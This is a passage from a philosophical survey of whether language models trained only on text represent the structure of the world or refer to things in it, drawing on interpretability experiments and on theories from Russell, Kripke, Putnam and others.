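For language models, Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector, or list of numbers, to the activation, which changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, an activation that would have produced "China" produced "Beijing", and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". The method was unreliable, since it often only moved the right city up the model's ranking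 and had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Still, the result suggests that the model uses the step from a country to its capital.

Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* explains what makes such relations usable. Modern language models contain attention heads, which compare activations at different places in the text. A head multiplies the corresponding numbers of two activations and adds up the results, so its output depends on how the two are related. Older recurrent networks compress what they have read into one running list of numbers and have no operation that computes relations between separate activations. Mallory argues that in such a network, the distance between two activations exists but represents nothing.

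Success relevance is harder to establish. Critics who deny that text alone can teach meaning often cite a thought experiment in which an octopus learns to imitate English messages on an undersea cable without having seen a coconut. Williams turns this worry into a challenge to his own account. If a system can represent only what its tasks concern, and all its inputs and outputs are text, then its tasks seem to concern only text. Its internal states might match word statistics, which match geography. The match with word statistics would then explain its success, and the match with geography would be a by-product.

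Williams answers by asking what the task is. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about what people write. To decide which standard applies, Williams asks why the behaviour persisted. Frogs snap at small, dark, flying things, and the habit survived because those things were usually food. A frog that catches a pellet has therefore failed, even though the pellet was small, dark and flying.

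For a language model, the corresponding history is its training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, and a false continuation goes uncorrected if people often write it. Later, people rate the model's answers and can mark one down because it is false, so its falsity affects how training changes the model. Williams concludes that the task of a model trained with human feedback can include getting facts right, even though the model only ever processes text.

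Williams does not rule out that a purely pre-trained model also exploits real structure. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a model might first work out the true capital and then adjust its answer, or it might rely only on which names tend to occur together. He proposes testing this with cases where the true pattern of countries and capitals differs from the pattern of names that often occur together. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers could push the model's activations towards each pattern and see which change improves performance more. For a purely pre-trained model, better performance means giving more probable continuations, while for a model trained on feedback it means giving more true answers.

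Chen and colleagues have done part of this. They moved models' activations for cities away from the values that best matched the real latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming the country. Williams points out that Chen's team scored pre-trained models against the facts, which on his account is the wrong standard, and did not test the rival match between activations and word statistics.

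The answer refutes the claim that text-bound systems could not possibly represent the world, but it depends heavily on the people who give the feedback. Raters reward what they believe, so if none of them had heard about Kraków, they would go on rewarding "Warsaw". Their feedback ties the model to the facts only as far as they know the facts. (This objection is an inference.) Søgaard raises another difficulty, against philosophers who hold that only chatbots can refer. If a model is already so good that feedback changes nothing in it, the models before and after feedback are identical, yet only the later one has the right history. This is less of a problem for Williams's account, because the earlier model might already exploit real structure, but the account still implies that two identical files can have different tasks.

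Søgaard thinks models already satisfy Shea's requirements. They draw inferences from distances in their geometry, and several studies found that models perform better the more closely their geometry matches that of another language or a database of facts. Williams's proposed experiment shows why this evidence is not quite enough. When a model's geometry improves, it usually matches both the world and the word statistics better, so a rise in performance does not show which match was responsible.

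### In what sense a model knows

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) proposes that a language model could have tacit knowledge, in the sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program with explicit knowledge stores a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and looks it up. A system conforms to a rule if it behaves as the rule describes. This is a very weak condition, since a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may conform equally to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it stores no statement of the rule but a single internal cause produces all the behaviour that the rule covers.

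Davies set three conditions: the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, inputs that express the same fact must lead to their outputs through a common cause, and those inputs must share some internal feature that activates the common cause. A network that had memorised every sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower would fail, because each sentence would have its own path to the answer. It might give exactly the same answers as a network with a common cause, but intervening would reveal the difference, because changing the common cause alters every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised path alters only one answer.

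Davies thought that neural networks could not meet the condition of a shared feature, because their activation for a word varies with its context. "Coffee" produces slightly different activations in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition to require only that the activations be close together, as they are in modern language models.

As evidence of a common cause, Budding cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to many rewordings of the question and left most other facts unchanged. After one such edit, which moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that the walk there passes the Brandenburg Gate. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Hase and colleagues found that edits worked about as well in parts of the model where Meng's method had not located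 the fact, so it is unclear where the common cause is, or whether it is in one place.

Tacit knowledge suits the structural view because it does not require the knower to have the concepts needed to state what it knows. People follow rules of grammar that they could not state. Likewise, a system could tacitly know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without any idea of what a tower is. But the requirement that inputs and outputs have meanings still allows a sceptic to object. Budding takes it as met because the words conventionally refer to things, but people maintain those conventions. A sceptic could accept the whole experiment and say that the model tacitly knows which words go with "Eiffel Tower". This objection is also an inference. Davies's account explains how a system can hold knowledge without a database, but it does not determine whether that knowledge is about the city or the word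 "Paris".

### Knowing a relation as a relation

On Russell's version of the view, a text-trained system must at least know the logical properties of relations independently of the particular things they relate. Two studies from autumn 2026 bear on this and at first appear to disagree.

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model two relationships among three individuals, such as that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then asked about a relationship that followed, such as who Carol's grandmother is. They used 14 settings of four types: family trees, orderings such as age, networks in which one thing promotes or suppresses another, and groupings of equivalent things. Models with more than about ten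 billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

To find out how the models stored the relationships, the researchers combined activations from different prompts. They recorded a model's activations for the family of Alice, Beth and Carol, and for a second family in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then replaced the activations at the first mention of Beth with those for Eve. If the model had attached "has mother Daisy" to Eve, it should have named Daisy as Eve's mother, but it named Alice. It also identified Carol as Eve's daughter, although the prompt's second statement still had Beth as Carol's mother. Eve had taken Beth's place in the entire tree, so the model seems to store a tree of empty places and attach the names to them separately.

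Qin and colleagues also found that names and places combine roughly by addition. If a(n, s) is the activation for name n in place s, then:

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_place(s)

Here φ_name(n) depends only on the name and φ_place(s) only on the place. It follows that moving a name from place s₁ to place s₂ should change the activation by the same amount whatever the name is:

a(n, s₂) − a(n, s₁) ≈ φ_place(s₂) − φ_place(s₁)

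The researchers measured this difference with one set of names, then added it to the activation for one member of another family and subtracted it from the activation for a second member. The model answered as if the two people had exchanged places. This worked in most settings and models. The larger Gemma models also accept images, so they are not strictly text-trained, but the Llama and Qwen models in the study take only text.

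This experiment comes about as close as any has to finding one of Newman's unlabelled maps inside a language model. It shows that a model can represent a pattern of relations apart from the names of the things related. It has no bearing on whether the model knows what a daughter is, because the "identity" that the researchers separated from structure is only a name. The family was also described only in the prompt, so the experiment concerns how models handle a description they have just read.

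In a further test, the researchers introduced an error that affected only one direction, by editing the stored values that lead from Alice's place in the tree back to a name. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now gave Daisy as Beth's mother, which contradicts the first answer. The edit seems to have left the tree intact and changed only the name retrieved for Alice's place, because the model could still get from Alice to Beth. However, the model had no check that its answers about mothers agreed with its answers about daughters.

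Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, studied facts that models learn in training. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 numbered states, with actions that lead from one state to another. In one world, "left" takes each state to a randomly chosen partner and "right" always undoes "left". They trained small networks on 95 per cent of the moves and tested them on the other 5 per cent, which all followed from the training moves and the rule. For example, if "left" leads from 2 to 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. The missing moves are like the untreated parts of Newman's screen.

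When the training paths showed every intermediate state, the networks learned all the moves they saw and did no better than chance on the rest. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training did not help. Detkov and Thomson used the same paths but hid the intermediate states, which forced the networks to combine moves. With this change, average accuracy was 96 per cent on worlds where one action undoes another, where the order of two actions makes no difference, or where one action equals two others in sequence. The networks did not learn under either method that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start.

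The researchers found a similar contrast in language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, which they trained further on sentences about 512 renamed people from the database Wikidata. When the sentences named the person in between, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models got only about 1 per cent of the untaught inverse and composition facts right. When the longer sentences left Ines out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", the models identified the grandparent 73 per cent of the time and correctly inferred a predecessor from a successor, or the reverse, 45 per cent of the time. Part of the success with grandparents came from a shortcut, because a model that has seen the second sentence only has to learn that "parent's parent" means "grandparent". In the artificial worlds, accuracy fell from 92 to 50 per cent when the researchers removed such shortcuts.

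Neither phrasing taught the models to get from parent to child. They could learn that Dana's parent is Ines and still fail to give Dana as Ines's child. The difficulty seems to come from siblings. Going to the successor and back always returns to the same person, but going up to a parent and down to a child may lead to a sibling. Parents in the data had 2.5 children on average. In artificial family trees where everyone had one child, a network trained with hidden intermediate states was 99 per cent accurate. Its accuracy was 63 per cent when each parent had a one-in-ten chance of a second child, and 3 per cent or less when the chance was three in four or more.

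The networks also did poorly on longer chains of reasoning. Those that had learned to combine two moves drew 95 per cent of the conclusions that followed directly from what they had seen, 49 per cent of those that needed one other conclusion first, and 15 per cent of those one step further away. Training on combinations of four moves raised the second figure from 49 to 95 per cent.

The two studies are compatible, because the models in the first read the facts in a prompt and those in the second had to learn them in training. A larger model might also do better on Detkov and Thomson's test, since their largest language model had four billion parameters and Qin and colleagues saw reliable inference only above about ten billion. But the contrast suggests that a model can know how "parent" and "child" are related, and reason correctly in both directions about a new family in a prompt, while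 storing the families it learned about in training only as one-way associations.

That would be less than Russell's version requires. In the structure of a real family, nobody is a parent of someone who is not their child. For well-known things the gap may do little harm, because describers state the facts from both ends. They write that Paris is the capital of France and also that the capital of France is Paris, so a model can learn each direction separately. The gap should be widest for people and places that appear in the training text only a few times, and always from the same direction. (Neither study tested this, and the prediction is an inference from their results.)

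## The view that text-trained systems know only text

A sceptic can accept every measurement of circles and family trees inside a model and still doubt what those patterns represent. Perhaps the model has learned only how people write about weekdays and families. On this view, a text-trained system knows the structure of text, and readers connect it to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

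### The octopus on the cable

The best-known version of the sceptic's argument is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages along an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually predicts B's replies with great accuracy. O then cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

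O handles small talk well. It doesn't know what a coconut is, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that after similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and O has nothing useful to send.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation M between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

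M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it, and intents concern things outside language. They argue that training data containing only expressions lack enough signal for anyone to learn this relation.

If this is right, O does not know the relata and could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. But O might still know how coconuts, ropes and catapults are related, just as someone can have Newman's map without knowing whom the dots stand for. To deny that as well, the sceptic needs a further premise. Bender and Koller supply one when they ask whether enough text would let O keep up the pretence. People always have new things to say, they answer, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". They assume that a system without meaning can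 only fall back on what people wrote in similar situations. A system that had learned how things are related could work out new answers instead. (Bender and Koller do not separate the two premises, and this analysis is an inference.)

The premise about memorising is less plausible than it was. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. A sceptic could reply that the web is full of advice about bears, whereas O's cable was not. But the larger models in Qin and colleagues' kinship tests worked out relationships in families that nobody had written about before, whose members had random strings of letters for names.

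Another of Bender and Koller's examples is a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub without seeing what any program does. Their point is that asking it to run a program would be absurdly unfair. They concede that some of this code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, but think that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise them. Models can now often predict what a short program will print without this help. That is only limited evidence that they can learn about physical things such as coconuts, however, because a program's output can itself be text.

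*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) treats the information missing from text as a matter of degree. It derives limits on how accurately a system could recover what a speaker meant from a representation of the text. These limits depend largely on mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a message could equally well express any of eight intents, and its wording narrows them to two. The wording has then supplied two of the three bits needed to identify the intent, and the third must come from elsewhere. High mutual information may explain why text-only models do so well, but the paper still identifies grounding outside language as what they lack.

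O still cannot pick out a coconut. This is a serious limitation, but proponents of the structural view already accept it. Bender and Koller even allow that what O learned reflects A's and B's intents and the meaning relation.

### Ruyant on what a language model is a model of

Philosophers of science have long asked what makes a pendulum equation or a city map represent one thing and not another. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks the same question about language models and concludes that a model represents whatever it is appropriate to use it to learn about, according to its makers, institutions or settled practice. Resemblance cannot be the whole answer, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Nor can the user's intention, because someone who tries to find their way round Brussels with that map is misusing it.

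Ruyant thinks that a language model represents "a certain class of appropriate linguistic production" rather than the structure of natural language. Its makers construct this class by filtering out insults and low-quality writing, then adjusting the model to behave like a helpful assistant. Parts of the model may match grammatical structure, but its output can also include the fact that astronomers dropped Pluto from the list of planets in 2006, which is not a fact about English. When a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for the English word and not for a kind of astronomical object. A conversation with a chatbot is a fiction in which the user imagines how a suitable conversation would go.

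Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that the models represent the world directly, and admits that they are debatable. One is that some tokens are only parts of words, such as "und", "es" and "ired" for "undesired", and parts of words do not stand for parts of things. But a map can be about Lisbon even though the letters of "Lisbon" on it don't stand for districts of the city.

Another argument for this view is that developers train the models on text, and would have used data from the world if they had wanted a model of the world. But climate scientists estimate past temperatures from the widths of tree rings, and their models are about temperature, even though the data are measurements of wood.

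Ruyant also points out that the makers call their products language models. The same companies offer them as sources of answers, which Ruyant regards as encouraging misuse. But on Ruyant's own theory, settled practice can establish what a model represents, and many people now use chatbots to learn about planets.

There is a deeper problem. Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that define the appropriate class of texts. If "Venus is a star" is inappropriate because it is false, a model has to get Venus right to represent that class correctly. Some of the world's structure is then already part of what the model represents. (These replies are inferences.)

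Ruyant may still be right that the models are for producing text. But the theory does not make representation depend on similarity, so it cannot show that a model's activations lack the structure of the world. It also leaves open whether the model itself exploits a correspondence between its activations and that structure, and Williams's answer to the worry about text-bound tasks depends on whether it does.

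### Whether models only borrow their connection to the world

In 1990 Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols that a system handles by formal rules become connected to what they stand for. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models avoid this problem without solving it.

They compare two routes from a person's situation h, which includes a question and some background knowledge, to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them, which yields P_human(h). On the other route, the person prompts a model and interprets its output, which yields P_AI(h). The model succeeds when it adds nothing that the texts do not support:

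P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

An answer passes this test if people could draw it from the designated texts, even if it is false. Air Canada's chatbot failed when it described a refund policy that the airline did not have. A customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna also failed when it correctly explained how to write some Python code, because Klarna's documents contain nothing about Python.

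People, unlike language models, are also connected to the world through experience. People who write "snow is white" have usually seen snow, and others can ask them to defend the claim. Floridi and colleagues argue that a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. The reader interprets the output as a claim about a city. Floridi and colleagues reply to Piantadosi and Hill that the relations between human concepts are grounded in perception and social practice, so copying the relations does not copy the meaning.

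Floridi and colleagues accept that patterns in human writing mirror the structure of the world and that models exploit those patterns, which is most of what the structural view requires. They answer that "inheritance is not possession". This seems wrong about structure. Someone who inherits a nautical chart possesses it and can use it to avoid the rocks, even though somebody else measured the depths. The heir may lack a way to take new measurements.

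The argument also threatens to prove too much. Floridi and colleagues extend it to models with cameras, because an image file is only another representation. But Russell's perceiver also has to infer the world from the end of a causal chain. They reply that people have experience and do not merely process representations. That may be an important difference, but it concerns the quality of what is received, which Russell's inference to structure does not use. (The chart and the comparison with Russell are inferences.)

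*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) develops the social part of the argument. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, it argues that meaning lies in the practice of giving and assessing reasons, so no internal model of the world could amount to meaning, however detailed. That claim could be true without casting doubt on the internal model. The paper also argues that every representation leaves something out, and that only people can determine which omissions are correct. This second objection is harder to answer for a system that only continues text, because it has no purpose beyond the text to judge omissions by.

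Floridi and colleagues finally argue from simplicity that if statistical pattern-matching explains a model's behaviour, nobody should add understanding to the explanation. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares such descriptions to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain the shape of the drainage system. Kelly credits Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, who also wrote the 2026 survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, with identifying a "deflationary fallacy", the assumption that a low-level description of a system rules out any higher-level one. For example, a model could predict tokens by using a map of the week, and both descriptions of it would be correct.

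The remaining argument for this view is that a model trained only on text cannot observe what its sources describe. If they conflict about Paris, it can compare them with one another but cannot check them against the city itself.

### Losing the evidence

Kelly makes a different objection in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*. Training compresses text by keeping what recurs. The form of a citation recurs, but the link between a particular claim and its evidence is specific to one occasion. A scholar who cites "Smith (2019)" is referring to something they have read, whereas a model produces the same words because they are a likely continuation. Kelly proposes as a law that compression preserves statistical structure but not this function of pointing to a source. A larger model will produce more convincing citations, and they may be accurate more often, but it will still not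 produce them by following the evidence.

One objection is that many systems now look up documents before they answer. Kelly replies that the search component then supplies the link to the source, so the compressed model still lacks it.

Kelly, however, does not claim that language models capture only text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes them as compressing the relations and concepts that language expresses, as well as the regularities of its wording. Kelly also accepts that a model's internal states might refer to things in the world. Kelly's objection is therefore to the word "know" in "knows the structure of the world", since a system could have the right structure without any evidence for it.

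People also lose track of their evidence. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France could not say where they learned it. And if thousands of texts describe what a famous experiment found, a model can learn the connection between the experiment's name and its result. Kelly would answer that learning this connection is still not the same as following the evidence. The objection is strongest for obscure sources, because the training text rarely repeats what they found.

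It also bears on the analogy with structural realism. Worrall trusts Fresnel's equations because they passed tests such as the bright spot in the shadow of a disc. A model can learn both the equations and the story of the spot from text, but its pre-training tested only its predictions of text. (These replies and the comparison with Worrall are inferences.)

### Textual adequacy

Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which he set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), concerns what the success of predictions entitles us to believe. A theory is empirically adequate, or "saves the phenomena", if what it implies about observable things is true. Accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. As *Constructive Empiricism* (2023) explains, van Fraassen still takes a theory's central statements literally. "Electrons exist" means that electrons exist, but a physicist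 can use the theory without believing it.

For a text-trained system, the phenomena are texts. One can therefore call a model textually adequate if it gives every continuation the probability with which people would actually write it, including in texts that were not in its training data. For every context c and next token t:

P_model(t | c) = P_people(t | c)

Pre-training pushes a model in this direction. In a given context, the average penalty for its predictions is:

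L(c) = −Σ_t P_people(t | c) log₂ P_model(t | c)

This penalty is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. (The term "textually adequate" and the parallel with van Fraassen are inferences, and come from none of these authors.)

A textually adequate model need not be truthful. Suppose that when people write about whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, four in five correctly write "invisible" and one in five write "visible". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.72 bits. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average penalty of 1.34 bits, so it is worse at predicting what people write even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability.

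Textual adequacy also differs from having the world's structure because it concerns only outputs. One model might predict sentences about stars by using an internal map of the sky, and another by using a huge list of which names people mention together. If they gave the same probabilities, they would be equally adequate. The list might be far too large for any real network, which is a reason to expect something more like a map, but it does not follow that the map matches the sky in every respect. If nobody had ever written about a certain star, a model could be perfectly adequate without it. (Newman's objection threatens to narrow the gap from the other side, by reducing a theory's Ramsey sentence to little more than its empirical adequacy.)

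Constructive empiricism supports a milder scepticism than Bender and Koller's or Ruyant's. On the analogous view of language models, "Venus is a planet" can be about Venus, but a model's success with text does not justify inferring that it has the structure of the solar system right. This is a reason to suspend judgement about whether the model has that structure right, but not to conclude that it knows only text.

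This scepticism has one technical advantage, which is that it is fairly clear what it means for a model's probabilities to fit texts, because texts already come as sequences of separate tokens. To compare a model with the sky, someone first has to describe the sky, for example by coordinates. Van Fraassen (2006), in *Representation*, asks what it means to fit phenomena into an abstract structure, and argues that constructive empiricism and structural realism both face this difficulty.

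But we can observe stars, unlike the electrons in van Fraassen's argument, even though the model cannot. Researchers can therefore compare its activations with a star catalogue instead of suspending judgement indefinitely. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts Ellie Pavlick's 2023 argument that researchers should settle such questions by studying the models' representations, not through thought experiments alone. To tell a map from a list, researchers have to change the suspected map and see whether the model's answers change with it, as they did with the circle of weekdays.

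## The view that text-trained systems refer to things in the world

A photograph of an identical twin looks equally like both twins, but it is a photograph only of the one who stood in front of the camera. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use this example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to explain the appeal of theories on which representation depends on causes. Similarly, Newman's map of four acquaintances fits any four people who know each other in a ring, but if somebody drew it to record how A, B, C and D know each other, it is a map of those four.

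If reference works like this, a text-trained system may not be missing the relata. Its internal structure might fit many things equally well, but its words could still be about particular cities and people, because they came from writers who were describing those cities and people.

### How a name reaches people who never met its bearer

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a name refers through its history. Roughly, parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name from them, and others pick it up from the friends. A speaker at the end of this chain refers to the same person, perhaps without knowing anything true about them. Cappelen and Dever explain in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that something outside the speaker's mind fixes the reference, and that the chain may have started before the speaker was born.

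Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, a student who has never heard of Peano and reads in a one-sentence article that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The article is wrong; the proof was Gödel's. When Luke repeats the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, he would have said something true about Gödel.

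This is awkward for Grover Maxwell, who thought that we refer to things we have never encountered by describing them. Luke's description fits Gödel, but his name refers to Peano. Maxwell could answer that Luke has another description available, "the person my source calls Peano", and some philosophers do defend a theory of that kind. But this description works only because it mentions the history of the name. (The application to Maxwell is an inference.)

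Hilary Putnam made a similar point about general terms. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both say the same things about "water", but each group refers to its own liquid.

Suppose the two planets in Putnam's story also had identical training text, and engineers on both trained a model in exactly the same way. The two models would be identical files, but "water" would refer to H₂O in the output of one and to XYZ in the output of the other. No measurement of their activation geometry could reveal the difference. If Kripke and Putnam are right, researchers cannot discover what a model's words refer to just by looking inside the model.

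### Whether a model joins the chain

If ants crossing a patch of sand happened to trace the sentence about Peano, they would not have said anything about him. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model that trains on Luke's article and then produces the same sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke. They reject the argument that a model cannot refer because it receives only strings of symbols. The strings in its training text have histories that lead back to Peano, and those histories count whether or not the model has access to them. Luke has no access to them either, since he thinks his word leads back to whoever proved the theorem.

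According to Mandelkern and Linzen, whether a model refers to something with a name depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Kripke thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention and starts a new chain of use. The intention cannot be very demanding, because small children refer to people without any thought of a linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even this intention, which might require consciousness or goals of its own.

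They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. If Izzy learned to write competently about Peano, most people would accept that he was referring to Peano. The example makes it hard to insist that reference requires perception. It is weaker support for the claim that a model can refer, because Izzy is a human being and nobody doubts that he has intentions. In one message, he asks to be let out.

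Others have argued that models' words can refer whether or not models belong to our speech community. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, deny that models belong to it. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Lederman and Mahowald think the words refer anyway, because models are causally sensitive to whether their training data are intelligible. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes Koch's argument that models inherit reference from their training data, at least for proper names and some general terms.

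Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that too many philosophers have asked whether models have meaningful mental states. Words belong to a language that already exists, so a speaker can use them meaningfully without supplying the meaning. Grindrod applies Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes a name's producers, who know the thing it names and keep the name tied to that thing, from its consumers, who pick the name up from others. Many people who describe Paris are producers, because they can notice when somebody applies the name to the wrong city. On this account, models can use names but cannot be producers.

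Some philosophers do not accept that history fixes meaning. Semantic internalists, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) explains, think a word gets its meaning from the concept a speaker associates with it. The paper argues that a model would have difficulty meeting this condition even for the word "and", however rich its internal structure, because a rule for joining two statements expresses "and" only if the statements already have content.

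### Two conditions for an internal state

So far the question has been about the words a model produces. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the activations inside the model, which are lists of numbers, could refer to things in the world without depending on people to interpret them. This is a version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Connecting the numbers to more representations does not solve it. If a system links the word "football" to stored images of people kicking, someone still has to explain what makes those images represent people kicking. For the same reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think that adding a camera is enough.

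The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Selection is required because information is everywhere and cannot be mistaken. Smoke from a machine at a concert, for example, does not count as a mistake about fire. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and in certain illusions they respond where there is no edge. We can call this a mistake because evolution selected those cells for detecting edges, in the same sense that it selected hearts for pumping blood.

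Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-only models can carry information about the world through the people who describe it. Most people, for example, have never been near enriched uranium and rely on others who have when they talk about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model is substantially different because it depends on others for everything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument that models meet the selection condition is close to Williams's argument that human feedback can give a model tasks beyond text. If the people who judge a model's answers prefer accurate ones, training on their feedback preserves the internal states that help the model to be accurate. Grindrod objects that models are already impressive without this training, so it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether there is meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are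 not trying to explain why models are impressive, and that many simple animals have meaningful internal states without doing anything impressive.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue more tentatively that pre-training alone could be enough in some domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". They report that the researchers could read the contents of each of the 64 squares from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited the activations to change the contents of a square, the predicted moves changed to match. A record of the board helps in predicting moves, so training selected for it. But Othello has fixed rules, unlike most of what people write about. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the rules work rather like a grammar, so it is unclear how much the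 example proves about models of physical things.

Both conditions concern the past. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore accept the strange consequence that if a network's randomly set weights happened to match a trained model's exactly, its states would refer to nothing, even though it would give the same answers. The two identical files on Earth and Twin Earth illustrate the same point.

### What a state for "Paris" was selected for

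Coelho Mollo and Millière introduce reference with the example of Paris, which both a word and a map can refer to. Suppose a model has an internal state, P, that becomes active when it processes text about the city. Whether P refers to Paris is a good test of their conditions. They do not take the example this far, so the reasoning below is an inference.

P carries information about Paris because P depends on the text, the text depends on the people who described Paris, and their descriptions depend on the city. But P also carries information about the word "Paris" and about what people say about the city. Everything along this chain meets the information condition, so the history of selection has to determine which one P refers to.

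The word "Paris" is the easiest candidate to rule out. It is also the name of a Trojan prince and a town in Texas, and people can write about the city without using the word, for example by calling it the French capital. If P tracked the word, it would respond to the prince and not to "the French capital". According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the same core features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, so those features do not track a particular string of letters.

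P may instead track what people say about Paris, however they word it, and this is much harder to rule out. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of answers about the city, each with one true answer and one false. They choose the true answer in 95 pairs, but in the other five they share a popular mistake and choose the false one. A state that made the model match the city would help it in 95 cases and hurt it in five, while a state that made it match the judges' beliefs would help it in all 100. On a simple count, training selects for matching the judges' beliefs.

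The mathematics of one common method, direct preference optimisation, gives the same impression. It adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

−log σ(β [log(P_new(a) / P_old(a)) − log(P_new(b) / P_old(b))])

Here a is the answer the judge preferred and b is the one the judge rejected. P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the model gives an answer before and after tuning, β is a positive constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Paris does not appear in the formula and makes a difference only by affecting which answer the judge prefers.

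A defender of the view could reply that the five cases are errors in the selection. The judges' beliefs are right in the other 95 cases because of what Paris is like, and the developers asked for true answers, not popular ones. Similarly, a pupil who learns from a textbook with a misprint ends up with a false belief about Paris, not a true belief about the textbook. But the pupil could already think about cities before opening the book, and the question is whether the model can think about them.

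Philosophers disagree in the same way about simpler creatures. Williams counts a frog that catches a pellet as having failed to get food. Karen Neander, whose theory Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, holds that the corresponding state in a toad represents something small, dark and moving, because such things reliably produce it. On her account, a toad that sees a pellet has seen it correctly. P could represent the city by Williams's standard, but by Neander's it more likely represents what people write about the city, because text reliably produces P.

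Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided, because they see theories of representation as scientific explanations. That is reasonable for toads, since little depends on whether a toad represents flies or small dark things. But the dispute with the sceptic is entirely about whether P represents the city or the writing.

Experiments can partly narrow down what a model's states refer to. Paris, at about 48.9 degrees north, is further north than Montreal, at 45.5, though many people would guess the opposite because Montreal's winters are colder. If a model's states placed the two cities correctly even where the surrounding text suggested the popular guess, they would be tracking something more accurate than common opinion. But the model would have learned the latitudes from text too. No experiment on a text-trained system can separate the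 city from everything that the whole body of text implies about it, so deciding which of the two the states refer to requires a theory of representation.

Kripke's account does not need that step. If the model's word "Paris" continues the describers' use of it, the word refers to the city regardless of what P tracks. The case for reference is therefore stronger for a model's words than for its internal states. But this kind of reference is less impressive, because the word "Paris" in a photocopied atlas also refers to the city.

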